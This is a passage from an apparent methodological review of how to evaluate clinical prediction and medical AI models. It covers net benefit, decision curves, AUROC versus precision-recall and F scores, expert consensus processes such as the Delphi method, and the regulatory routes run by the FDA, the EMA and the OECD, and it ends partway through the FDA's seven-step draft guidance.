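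The raw counts can be used to check the threshold. Compared with operating on everyone, using ADNEX spares 296 women an unneeded operation and misses 20 malignancies, or about 15 women spared for each miss. A surgeon with a 10% threshold accepts one miss for every nine women spared, so they should welcome this trade. If they find it unacceptable, their threshold is probably lower than 10%.

The derivation assumes that a reported risk of 10% is a true risk of 10%. If a model reports 10% for women whose risk is 20%, surgeons who follow it will operate too late. Bad enough calibration near the threshold can make a model's net benefit lower than that of using no model. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a second line to the usual plot to show the model's net benefit after ideal recalibration. In the paper's simulated example,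 recalibration could improve net benefit substantially at thresholds from 10% to 60%. For ADNEX at 10%, the recalibrated result suggests that recalibration would add little.

Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Van Calster and colleagues report one for ADNEX, from 0.411 to 0.475, but note that using such intervals to judge utility conflicts with the principles of decision analysis. The surgeon has to act, and it is reasonable to choose the option with the higher expected benefit. Millard and colleagues see a use for intervals in a different decision, whether to recalibrate or collect more data.

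### Finding a range of thresholds

Van Calster and colleagues would choose a threshold by starting with the decision that the model supports and considering the consequences of a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. These consequences may vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the healthcare system and the clinician. Some researchers instead choose the threshold from the data, often by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues reject this because the index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

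A clinician can set a risk threshold without thinking in probabilities. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) point out that a clinician who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%. They add that a clinician who can't compare the harm of a biopsy with the harm of a delayed diagnosis can't use a cancer model anyway, because they won't know how to act on a predicted risk.

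For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues interpret the clinicians' range of 5% to 40% to mean that a risk below 5% is always too low for advanced surgery and a risk above 40% is always too high for a conservative approach. The commonly recommended 10% is near the bottom of that range. They don't break down the clinicians' answers, so a reader can't tell whether one surgeon or many chose 40%.

A decision curve shows how this disagreement affects the choice of model by plotting net benefit at every threshold in the range, along with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. The line for operating on everyone falls from 0.458 at a 5% threshold to 0.142 at 40%, because each unneeded operation counts for more at higher thresholds. ADNEX was above both lines over the whole range, so surgeons who disagree on the threshold could still agree that using ADNEX was better than operating on everyone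 or nobody, at least for women like these.

The net benefit curve is meant for comparing options at one threshold at a time, and its height shouldn't determine which threshold to use. Net benefit tends to be highest at low thresholds, where false positives carry little weight. A team that picked 5% for that reason would be deciding how much false positives matter based on what improves its score.

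The comparison also depends on how many women in the study had a malignancy. Nearly half did, so operating on everyone was hard to beat at low thresholds. If only 10% had one and ADNEX kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall to about 0.06. Its advantage over operating on everyone would still be larger than in the study, because that strategy would have a net benefit of zero.

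### AUROC or precision-recall for rare conditions

Many machine-learning researchers consider the AUROC misleading when a condition is rare, for the same reason that the Metrics Reloaded consortium preferred average precision for mammograms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, adds that a model can get much better at finding rare positive cases while its AUROC may barely change. It recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which researchers commonly calculate as average precision. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of models that predict whether bacteria will resist a drug, also prefers the AUPRC when resistance is rare but clinically critical.

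Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They accept that a model with a high AUROC can have a poor positive predictive value, but say the AUROC was never meant to measure usefulness. A metric that changes with prevalence doesn't thereby account for the harm each error does, because prevalence depends on the population and harm depends on the treatment. They also object that the AUPRC ignores true negatives and has no clear interpretation. A useless model's AUPRC equals the share of people with the condition, so ADNEX's 0.89 would mean something very different in a population where one woman in a hundred had a malignancy.

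The AUROC and average precision also reward improvements differently. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who have the disease are in second and eighth place. Moving the first from second to first place raises the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63, and so does moving the other from eighth to seventh. But average precision rises from 0.38 to 0.63 with the first change and only to 0.39 with the second.

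This may be what a clinic wants if it can see only one patient, but it's a problem if the people near the top come mostly from one group. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue from a mathematical analysis that the AUPRC is not generally better for rare conditions. They warn that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the condition is more common, which could widen disparities. The antimicrobial resistance review accepts this risk and recommends reporting both measures.

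*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) draws on work by the statistician David Hand, who showed that the AUROC of a calibrated model can be read as an average misclassification loss over many thresholds, weighted by the model's own predictions. The AUROC can therefore treat a missed cancer as worse for one model than for another, even when both are tested on the same patients, and no clinician chose either weighting.

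*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), published since the guidance, supports the middle position. It describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet, and concludes that neither measure is always preferable and that neither shows the burden of false positives by itself. That seems right. A team worried about false alarms should report how many there are at its threshold, or use net benefit, rather than rely on a different area under a curve. The case for the AUPRC is stronger in lesion detection, where nobody can count the true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about such tasks.

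They also reject the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve with acceptable sensitivity or specificity. Their objection applies to any fixed minimum, including holding sensitivity at a required level and reporting specificity. In the earlier chest CT example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% found 9 more tumours and flagged 810 more healthy scans, or 90 false alarms per extra tumour found. Doctors who insist on 99% are acting as if their threshold were about 1%. If tumours were ten times rarer, the same demand would mean about 900 false alarms per extra tumour and a threshold of about 0.1%. The same minimum sensitivity therefore implies a different trade when the population changes. A team that has to meet a minimum should at least work out that trade and ask clinicians whether they accept it.

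### F1 and the Matthews coefficient

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Assel and Vickers found fewer than 100 medical papers mentioning F scores for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023. They object that F1 can rank tests in an order that no sensible clinician would choose.

In the paper's example, 20% of patients have a dangerous cancer. Doctors would do at most 10 to 20 biopsies to find one case, so their risk thresholds for a biopsy run from 5% to 10%. Four tests are available. The last column below comes from applying the Matthews coefficient formula to them.

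| Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit at 10% | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.111 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.144 | 51% | 0.40 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.146 | 48% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 47% | 0.151 | 48% | 0.38 |

F1 is highest for the test that misses 40% of cancers. That test has a net benefit of 0.111, the same as biopsying everyone. The test with 99% sensitivity has the highest net benefit. Compared with the test with 95% sensitivity, it requires only four more biopsies for each extra cancer found, and these doctors would accept at least ten.

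A team can give sensitivity more weight by replacing F1 with F2 or F3, which use higher values of a parameter called beta. But the right beta depends on how common the cancer is, so a team can't fix it in advance from clinical values alone. When Assel and Vickers tried F2, it put the 99% test first but ranked the 90% test above the 95% one. F3 got the order right, but not when they lowered the share of patients with cancer to 12.5%. At that level, moving from the 90% test to the 99% test requires 11 biopsies per extra cancer found, slightly more than doctors with a 10% threshold would accept, yet F3 still scores the 99% test higher.

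F scores also can't assess the option of testing nobody, which may be the best one. If a cancer affects one person in a thousand, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find 8 of the 10 cancers among 10,000 people and raise 999 false alarms. For a doctor willing to do at most 20 biopsies to find one cancer, the test has a negative net benefit, so using it is worse than testing nobody.

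The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between a model's classifications and the true outcomes. *TRIAGE*, which covers how to assess clinical AI, recommends it for imbalanced data because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and doesn't depend on which class counts as positive. The antimicrobial resistance review calls it the most robust metric for such data and cites an example by Chicco and Jurman in which a poor classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95 but a Matthews coefficient of −0.03.

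That example shows that the coefficient can expose a classifier that has learned almost nothing, but not that it can choose between useful classifiers when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the cancer example, the coefficient and F1 are highest for the same test, and the coefficient fell when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX. A measure that treats the two classes alike can't account for a missed cancer being worse than an unneeded biopsy. The coefficient could still be useful for flagging models that do little more than guess the more common class.

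### Net benefit or expected cost

Expected cost is the other main way to weigh unequal errors. It adds up the false negatives and false positives, each multiplied by its cost, and divides by the number of patients. Van Calster and colleagues recommend either net benefit or expected cost. Net benefit uses the threshold that follows from the costs, while expected cost, as they calculate it, uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost in the data.

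If a missed malignancy counts as nine times as bad as an unneeded operation, the corresponding threshold for ADNEX is 10%. The expected cost at that threshold is (9 × 20 + 164)/894, or 0.385. The lowest expected cost in the data was 0.355, at a threshold of 6%. Recalibration left that minimum unchanged but moved the best threshold to 15%. The lowest expected cost across thresholds does not measure calibration, because changing the threshold can make up for probabilities that are too low or too high.

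The choice between net benefit and expected cost therefore depends on how people will use the model. If surgeons will see the probability and apply their own threshold, net benefit is the better metric, since it penalises misleading probabilities. If a hospital will build a fixed cut-off into its software and adjust it on local data, expected cost shows how well the model could perform at the best threshold. Millard and colleagues caution that this estimate is likely to be optimistic, because a hospital can't know the best threshold for its future patients.

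If both measures use the same threshold, they can't disagree about which model is better. Scale the two costs so that a false negative costs 1 − t and a false positive costs t. Then:

Net benefit = share of people with the condition − expected cost / (1 − t)

For ADNEX at 10%, the scaled cost is 0.0385, and 0.485 − 0.0385/0.9 gives the same net benefit as before, 0.443. Only the expected cost in the equation can differ between models tested on the same patients, so the model with the lower cost always has the higher net benefit.

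*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) raises a different complaint about net benefit, that a perfect model scores only the share of people with the condition (0.485 in the ADNEX data) rather than 1. Dividing by that share gives a standardised version with a maximum of 1, on which ADNEX scores 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues accept both versions. They report that some data scientists and clinicians find the standardised one convenient for comparing populations, while decision scientists object that how common a condition is affects how much good a model can do. For a hospital deciding whether a model is worth using, the unstandardised version is probably more useful because it counts patients.

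### Patients who differ and hospitals with limited capacity

A single risk threshold can't suit every patient. Assel and Vickers compare a young, healthy patient who is worried about cancer with an older one who has other illnesses and dislikes invasive procedures. The younger patient would want a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer. This is one reason Assel and Vickers prefer a decision curve to any metric that needs a single threshold.

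A decision curve works well for comparing models when one model is best at every threshold. When two curves cross, choosing between the models requires combining the results at different thresholds. The Brier score already does this by averaging the loss from errors over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In 2017, critics including Assel and Vickers objected that no clinician would use most of those thresholds. Flores and colleagues address this objection with a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range.

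They tested it on models of breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for offering it range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted to work well near 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four tested, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. When the score covered only the plausible range of thresholds, the same model had the best score, about 18% lower than the rest. A team using the ordinary score would have rejected the model that did best for the tamoxifen decision. This is one example on one data set, chosen by the people who devised the method, but the mechanism applies generally.

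Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit over the range because net benefit gives every true positive the same value. Two men with prostate cancer may agree on how bad it would be to die of it but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Treatment is then worth less to the man who minds the side effects more. The Brier score instead keeps the direct penalty for a missed case fixed and lets the penalty for overtreatment vary, which they consider more coherent when preferences differ.

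Millard and colleagues find that neither approach is right in general. Net benefit assumes that missing a case does the same harm at every threshold, while the Brier score assumes that the harms of the two errors always add up to the same total. In prostate cancer screening, older men have higher thresholds partly because they have fewer years of life to gain and partly because they face more complications. As age increases, a missed case therefore does less harm and a false alarm does more, but the two changes need not cancel out. They advise working out how much harm each error does in the particular setting before averaging. *The continuous net benefit* (2026) proposes another summary over a range of decisions and tests it on two examples from heart disease prevention. It offers the measure as a complement to decision curves, which seems sensible because any average can hide a group of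 patients for whom the model does badly.

A threshold treats each patient separately, but when capacity is limited, giving one patient a place means refusing another. A hospital with 400 places for advanced surgery can't operate on all 578 women whom ADNEX flagged, so it would have to take the 400 at highest risk. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of places is fixed, sensitivity, positive predictive value and net benefit among the patients selected all rank models in the same order. Because every model fills 400 places, a model that selects one more true positive must select one fewer false positive, so their relative weight no longer affects the ranking.

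Clinicians' values still matter in deciding whether to fill all 400 places. If only 300 women have a risk above the surgeons' threshold, filling the other 100 places would do more harm than good. The ranking measures can't show this because they don't measure calibration. A hospital that is short of places could choose between models by the number of true positives among the patients it can treat, then use net benefit to check that the last patients admitted are above the threshold. Flores and colleagues suggest the AUROC if the hospital doesn't yet know how many places it will have. The AUROC therefore suits a hospital managing a queue better than one making a separate decision for each patient.

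## Reaching agreement among experts on which metrics to use

Few people know both how a false alarm affects a patient and how a metric behaves when a disease is rare. Much of the published guidance on metrics therefore comes from groups, which most often use the Delphi process of repeated surveys.

### How a Delphi process runs

The organisers start by recruiting a panel. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes how a steering group invited 169 experts in September 2019, including clinicians, statisticians, regulators, patients and funders. The people the group contacted could suggest others.

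In a traditional Delphi process, the organisers ask open questions in the first survey and turn the answers into statements. In a modified one, the organisers write the statements beforehand. *Reporting Guideline for Therapeutic Immersive Virtual Reality Interventions* notes that a modified process usually takes two or three rounds instead of at least four, but gives the organisers a more active role in producing the consensus.

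Panel members then rate each statement privately, often on a nine-point scale. The organisers send back a summary of the ratings with anonymous comments, and everyone rates again. A statement passes if support reaches a cut-off the organisers set before the vote. If a statement fails, the organisers can reword it and put it to another vote. Keeping the ratings private makes it easier for a junior member to disagree with a famous professor.

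*Guidance for reporting artificial intelligence technology evaluations for ultrasound scanning* is a typical example. It presents a checklist for studies of AI that helps anaesthetists with ultrasound. In the first round, 67 of 70 recruits voted and 17 items met the cut-off. The organisers reworded three items in response to comments and added three new ones. In the second round, 63 people voted, and 25 attended a final roundtable.

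### Workshops and the nominal group technique

Other groups meet in person. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* reports on a three-day workshop in Hanover in February 2025, where 29 researchers split into six small groups to write about the problems of trustworthy healthcare AI and commented on each other's drafts. The organisers preferred a workshop to a Delphi process because they wanted new connections between fields rather than a tally of existing opinions. The comments were not anonymous, and the organisers also contributed to the text. A workshop like this is good for producing ideas, but a confident speaker can sway the others, and the resulting document doesn't show how many people agree with each point.

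The nominal group technique falls between the two. Each participant silently writes down ideas, and a facilitator goes round the table taking one idea at a time from each person until none are left. The group discusses the list to make sure everyone understands it. Each person then ranks the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

This takes an afternoon and works best with about five to twelve people, so it suits a team choosing metrics for one model. A Delphi process can include a hundred people in different countries, but it may take months or years, and misunderstandings are hard to clear up in the middle of a survey.

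### What six expert groups did

The most detailed attempt to agree on metrics is Metrics Reloaded, the framework for image analysis. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022. The panel began with 30 image analysis experts from three existing initiatives and grew to 73 people. Early surveys produced a shared vocabulary, a shortlist of metrics and a first set of questions for describing a task. Five expert groups then divided the work. Three wrote recommendations for particular types of image task, one dealt with general problems such as averaging, and one checked that the results would be useful to clinicians and biologists. A core team wrote the surveys and merged the drafts, but didn't answer the surveys itself.

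In June 2022 the consortium asked the public for comments on a draft, and 186 researchers responded. So many people asked for calibration metrics that the consortium added them, though it had planned to leave them out. The feedback also led it to add expected cost, which was well known in speech recognition but not in medical imaging.

The final vote covered ten parts of the framework, each of which needed more than 75% agreement. Nine passed at the first vote, with at most 7% of voters disagreeing. The part on calibration was revised twice, after which one member still disagreed.

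In a companion study, Reinke and colleagues repeatedly surveyed 62 experts and drew on public contributions to reach agreement on a list of 37 sources of metric-related pitfalls.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader guideline for trustworthy healthcare AI. Six three-person working groups drafted 55 recommendations, and a panel of 72 then rated them. In the sixth of eight rounds, 44 newcomers, including patient advocates and regulatory experts, voted on a nearly finished version. Most of the remaining disagreement came from unclear wording. By the final vote, the panel had 117 members from 50 countries, including some of the newcomers, and every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement.

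A European task force considered the narrower question of how much clinical evidence an AI device should need before approval. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues report in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* that 33 clinical experts voted on 11 statements in the first round. Each statement needed 70% agreement to pass. Six failed, and the task force revised them for a second round, in which 26 experts voted. Doctors from national regulators sat on the task force, and its leaders also presented drafts to regulators' working groups.

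The resulting score includes a grade for how widely developers have tested a model, from 1 for broad testing at other sites to 3 for testing only on data like the training data. The paper lists the usual metrics, such as sensitivity and the AUROC, and warns that they can make a model look better than it is when a condition is rare. In that case it suggests the area under the precision-recall curve, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against.

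DECIDE-AI is a 27-item guideline for reporting early, small-scale studies of AI in live clinical use. Its two-round Delphi process and consensus meeting involved 151 experts from 18 countries and 20 stakeholder groups, including patients and regulators.

| Group | Experts | Did regulators vote? | Did patients vote? | Result on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics Reloaded | 73 | None listed | None listed | Particular metrics for each type of image task |
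| Pitfalls study | 62 | None listed | None listed | A list of what can go wrong |
| DECIDE-AI | 151 | Yes | Yes | What to report, not which metric to use |
| FUTURE-AI | 117 | Regulatory experts, from round six | Patient advocates, from round six | An "adequate evaluation plan" that covers metrics |
| CORE-MD | 33, then 26 | Consulted separately | None listed | The usual metrics, with a warning about rare conditions |
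| Hanover workshop | 29 | No vote held | No patients present | Metric choice named as a problem, but not settled |

Only the groups that left the choice of metric open gave patients a vote. This partly reflects the groups' different aims, but FUTURE-AI's history suggests that approving an "adequate" plan is also much easier for 117 people than agreeing on what would be adequate. Most of the recommendations that its panel rejected in the first survey called for specific methods.

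The Hanover participants pointed to Metrics Reloaded as a useful step and wanted a standard framework for healthcare AI more generally.

### Core outcome sets

Clinical trials had a similar problem long before AI. Trials of the same disease often measured different outcomes, which made their results hard to combine and let researchers emphasise whichever outcome looked best. A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial in a particular condition should measure and report, though researchers can add others.

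The COMET initiative (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) promotes core outcome sets and keeps a public database of them. Developers of a set commonly run a Delphi process in which both patients and clinicians rate the outcomes. COMET also maintains survey software, and the organisers of the 2019 survey on AI trials used it.

A core outcome set lists what to measure, and researchers usually decide how to measure it in a separate step. They might first agree that pain matters and then compare pain questionnaires. Groups choosing AI metrics could do the same. Patients may have no view on the AUROC, but they can say whether they care more about a late diagnosis or an unnecessary biopsy, and a statistician can then look for a metric that reflects their answer.

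Publishing a core set doesn't ensure that researchers use it. Most rheumatoid arthritis trials measure the core set for that disease, which dates from the 1990s, but for some other conditions hardly any trials use the core set. Regulators' guidance has long recommended similar measures for rheumatoid arthritis, which probably encouraged its use. A panel that wants researchers to use its metrics therefore has a reason to involve regulators beyond their expertise.

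### Does agreement justify a metric?

A developer who justifies a metric by saying that an expert panel recommended it is relying on an argument like this:

1. Each panel member is more likely than not to be right about which metric suits a task.
2. Members make different mistakes, so combining their opinions cancels many of them out.
3. The panel includes everyone whose knowledge or interests bear on the choice.
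4. The final vote shows what members believe after considering each other's reasons.
5. The developer's task is the same kind of task that the panel considered.
6. So the recommended metric is probably suitable.

*Towards reporting guidelines of research using whole-body vibration* states the usual assumption behind the Delphi method, that the combined opinion of several people is closer to the truth than one person's opinion. Whether this holds depends on how accurate the experts are and how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of picking the better of two metrics, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of a panel of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 73 about 96% of the time. But if the experts all learned from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, a panel of 73 is right only 60% of the time, like a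 single expert. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel of 73 is wrong about 96% of the time.

Experts can share errors about metrics because researchers copy metrics from one another. In 2018, the organisers of a cell competition redefined "mean average precision" by replacing the formula for precision, TP/(TP + FP), with TP/(TP + FP + FN), which Reinke and colleagues point out is the formula for a different metric, Intersection over Union. Experts who had learned the term from the influential papers that adopted this definition could all have agreed on the wrong one. Experts can also overlook the same metric. The large panel of imaging experts behind Metrics Reloaded did not include expected cost until outsiders suggested it. The consortium then judged it generally better than the standard imaging metric for ordered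 categories, such as grades of disease.

**Membership** also affects the result. In the Metrics Reloaded consortium, 66% of members had a technical background, 24% a mixed one and 7% a clinical one, which is about five people. If all 73 members had voted, a recommendation could have passed without the support of 18, so all five clinicians could have objected without stopping it. The organisers often largely control who takes part and what they vote on. In *Swiss digital pathology recommendations*, for example, the leaders of the working groups recruited the members who wrote the statements.

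A panel's membership can change during the process too. In the ultrasound project, the share of participants from industry fell from 30% in the first round to 12% at the final roundtable, while the share of Europeans rose from 49% to 72%.

The same experts can endorse conflicting advice. Ben Van Calster and Gary Collins belonged to the Metrics Reloaded consortium, which recommends F scores and the Matthews coefficient for some classification tasks. They also helped write later guidance that advises against using either to judge medical prediction models. The two groups had different tasks in mind, so their advice isn't necessarily contradictory, but a developer could cite "expert consensus" for either position. Agreement between panels can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because panels can share members. At least four people, including Collins and Lena Maier-Hein, belonged to both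 Metrics Reloaded and FUTURE-AI.

Some of the disagreement is about values, and the calculation about majorities doesn't apply to that part. Experts can't look up how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. Patients and professionals gave very different answers in the bowel cancer study, and a larger panel of professionals would only have given a more precise estimate of the professionals' view.

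**Cut-offs** for agreement are somewhat arbitrary. CORE-MD required 70% support and Metrics Reloaded more than 75%, while FUTURE-AI used 90% to pick out recommendations after its first survey. In the CORE-MD vote, 80% of experts supported the idea of a scoring system for devices, which met CORE-MD's cut-off but would have missed one of 90%. Fixing the cut-off in advance stops organisers from adjusting it to get the result they want, but doesn't justify the number they choose. Rising agreement between rounds is also hard to interpret. Members may have been persuaded or grown tired of arguing, and those who disagreed most may have left.

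A high agreement percentage can hide a minority's warnings. Median agreement with the parts of the Metrics Reloaded decision tree was 93%, but some of the experts doubted whether anyone should use separate calibration metrics. Suppose 100 patients each have a 5% risk of disease and another 100 each have a 35% risk. If a model gives all 200 a 20% risk and 40 turn out to have the disease, the model looks perfectly calibrated even though its estimate is wrong for every patient. The dissenting experts preferred to rely on proper measures such as the Brier score, which improves when a model distinguishes the two groups. In this example, the expected score would improve from 0.16 to about 0.14 if the model gave each group its true risk.

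Several of these objections have good replies. Maier-Hein and colleagues published the dispute about calibration and the reasons for their final recommendation, so readers can judge it for themselves. Rademakers and colleagues also report that their experts could not agree on whether to certify software companies rather than assess each product. Public consultation can expose errors that a panel's members share, as it did with expected cost. Without a panel, people usually choose metrics by habit, so even an imperfect panel that explains its choices is probably an improvement.

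Researchers can also test a metric after a panel has chosen it, by checking whether it ranks models as clinicians would and whether better scores go with better patient outcomes. A panel's agreement is fairly strong evidence that a metric avoids known mathematical problems, because members can check each other's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the metric reflects what patients want or predicts what will happen to them. The agreement also carries less weight when a developer uses the metric for a different purpose, such as confirming a diagnosis instead of screening.

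### A sequence for one project team

A team evaluating a single model can use a shorter process than a two-year Delphi. The following sequence combines parts of the methods above, but nobody has tested the combination. It is designed for seven voters: two clinicians who would use the model, two patients, a statistician, a developer and someone who knows the regulations. At least one clinician should come from a hospital that didn't help develop the model. A nonvoting facilitator with no stake in the model runs the process. For a toxicology model, laboratory scientists and the people who decide which compounds to develop could replace the clinicians and patients.

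1. The clinicians write a page describing who will be tested, what happens after each result and what doctors do now without the model. The regulatory specialist adds the claim that the developer wants to make and any measures that the regulator requires.
2. The clinicians and patients meet without the developer to discuss what each type of error would do to a patient. The facilitator asks for answers in numbers of people, such as how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one more cancer.
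3. The developer explains what the model produces and where the test data come from. The statistician prepares a shortlist of metrics and uses invented results to show which of several models each metric would favour. The statistician also explains any confusing terms, since "precision" means positive predictive value to a machine-learning researcher but often something else to a doctor.
4. Everyone privately rates each metric and gives a reason. The facilitator circulates the ratings and reasons without names.
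5. The whole team meets to discuss the metrics that people disagree about, then rates them again in private. A metric passes if six of the seven voters support it, a rule that the team agrees on before the first rating. This means that the others can't outvote both patients or both clinicians.
6. The team settles the metrics and records any objections before anyone sees the model's final test results.

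If the team is deadlocked, the facilitator should find out what the disagreement is about. When it concerns a fact, such as whether a metric changes as a disease becomes rarer, the statistician can usually settle it with a calculation or a simulation. If people have different uses in mind, such as screening and confirming a diagnosis, the team should evaluate each use separately, with different metrics if necessary.

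A disagreement about values is harder to resolve, and averaging the two sides' weights could produce one that nobody supports. The team can instead compare the models under each side's weight, on data it won't use in the final test. If the same model does best under both weights, the disagreement may not matter for this decision, just as surgeons with different thresholds could still agree on using ADNEX. If different models do best, the senior clinician responsible for the service should choose the main metric, and the team should commit to reporting the results under both weights.

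## What regulators ask of a metric and when to involve them

A regulator may not accept a metric as evidence even if clinicians, patients and statisticians agree on it. Regulators influence the choice of metrics by advising developers about single products, qualifying measurement tools that many developers can reuse, and setting general expectations for a whole type of product. Advice on a single product takes a few months, while general guidance for a product type can take years.

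### Advice on a single product

Before applying to market a device in the United States, a developer can send the FDA a pre-submission, a written request for feedback. The developer describes the device, its context of use and the planned study, then asks specific questions. These have to be about the plan, because reviewers don't assess results at this stage. The FDA charges no fee and aims to answer in writing within about 70 days, and the developer can also ask for a meeting.

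Regulators can give more useful answers to precise questions. Suppose the makers of the lung CT software described earlier want hospitals to use it to rule out disease. If they ask whether the AUROC is acceptable, the FDA can only say that it depends. They could instead propose a minimum specificity at 99% sensitivity and ask whether reaching it would support a claim that radiologists don't need to read scans the software classifies as negative. Reviewers could then object to the metric, the numbers, the reference standard or the claim.

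Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review, published a pre-submission of this kind in October 2024. According to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the firm asked whether a language model separate from the device could score a second set of test cases. It also asked whether repeating a performance test nightly would be enough to catch a cloud provider changing the underlying model without notice.

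The FDA intends to stand by its feedback on a plan if the later application matches that plan and no important new safety issue has come up. A developer who gets agreement on a metric for screening but then applies to market the device for confirming diagnoses can no longer rely on that agreement.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, offers a similar service called scientific advice. It is relevant to AI when a model selects patients for a drug trial or measures the trial's outcome. A working party of experts drafts answers to a company's questions, usually within 40 to 70 days, and the company pays a fee. The advice binds neither side, but a company that departs from it must explain why in its application for approval.

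In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices; the EMA does not approve them. EU law forbids a notified body from offering consultancy to the manufacturers it assesses, so a device developer can ask its notified body how the assessment works but can't ask for help designing the evaluation.

### Qualifying a tool for repeated use

Under the FDA's Medical Device Development Tools programme, anyone can submit a measurement tool for qualification. The submitter first sends a proposal and then, if the FDA accepts it, a full package of evidence. Once the FDA qualifies the tool for a stated context of use, device developers can rely on it in that context without proving again that it works. The programme covers clinical outcome assessments (such as questionnaires), biomarker tests, and non-clinical models (such as simulations).

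The first tool to qualify, in 2017, was the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, a survey of people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily life, scored from 0 to 100. Green, Porter and colleagues (2000) had tested it in *Development and evaluation of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire*. Average scores changed by 4 points or less among 39 patients whose condition stayed stable for three months, and by 15 to 40 points among 39 who recovered from a serious worsening. A good measure of health should behave like this, changing when patients get better or worse and otherwise staying stable.

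The EMA's equivalent is the qualification of novel methodologies. The agency can give confidential advice on a method that still needs work or, after inviting public comments on a draft, publish an opinion that the method is acceptable for a particular use.

In March 2025 the EMA issued its first such opinion on an AI tool. AIM-NASH helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. PathAI trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool for scoring of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the tool gave the same score when it read a slide again. It also found that, with an expert panel's reading as the reference, pathologists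 who used the tool were more accurate than those who worked alone on inflammation and swollen cells, and not appreciably worse on fat and scarring.

The EMA concluded that the tool's scores vary less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. This is good evidence of reliability and fairly good evidence of agreement with experts, but a tool that learned from pathologists may also have learned any mistakes they share. The EMA's opinion covers only a locked version of the model, so a major update would need a new qualification. The FDA qualified the same tool in December 2025 under a separate programme for drug development.

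Neither agency's programme would qualify the AUROC or net benefit as a good metric in general, because each qualification applies only to a specific context of use. A developer could more plausibly seek qualification for a complete test, with cases, reference answers and a scoring rule, but paying for the evidence would also help its competitors.

### Toxicity models and the OECD principles

Toxicologists and regulators have written general terms together. In March 2002, scientists from industry, universities and government met in Setúbal, Portugal, to discuss when a regulator should trust a model that predicts a chemical's toxicity from its structure. They proposed six principles. An expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, merged the two on statistics, and the member countries adopted the resulting five in 2004. A model should have:

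1. a defined endpoint
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

"Toxic to the liver" is not a defined endpoint, because one laboratory might measure enzymes in rats and another might count dead cells in a dish. The fourth principle separates three properties that a single score can combine. Goodness-of-fit is how well the model matches its training data, robustness is how well it performs when the modeller leaves out some of those data, and predictivity is how well it performs on compounds that were not in the training data. The OECD sets no pass mark for any of them.

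A model's domain of applicability, the types of chemical for which it gives reliable predictions, also affects how to read a metric. Suppose one model makes predictions for 400 of 1,000 compounds and gets 380 right, while another makes predictions for 900 and gets 792 right. The first is more accurate (95% against 88%), but the second gives 412 more correct answers. As with missing images, leaving out the difficult compounds raises the score, so reports should include the share of compounds for which the model made predictions.

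Drug regulators have since built on the scientists' principles. The principles describe what makes a model credible, and regulators decide separately what its predictions may replace. Under ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities that might damage DNA, a company can screen an impurity with two models that follow the OECD principles, one based on expert rules and the other on statistics. If neither flags the impurity, the company doesn't need a laboratory test. Requiring both models to clear an impurity makes a missed hazard less likely but produces more false alarms.

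### Seven steps for AI in drug decisions

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug, for example about its safety or manufacturing quality. The FDA proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's context of use.
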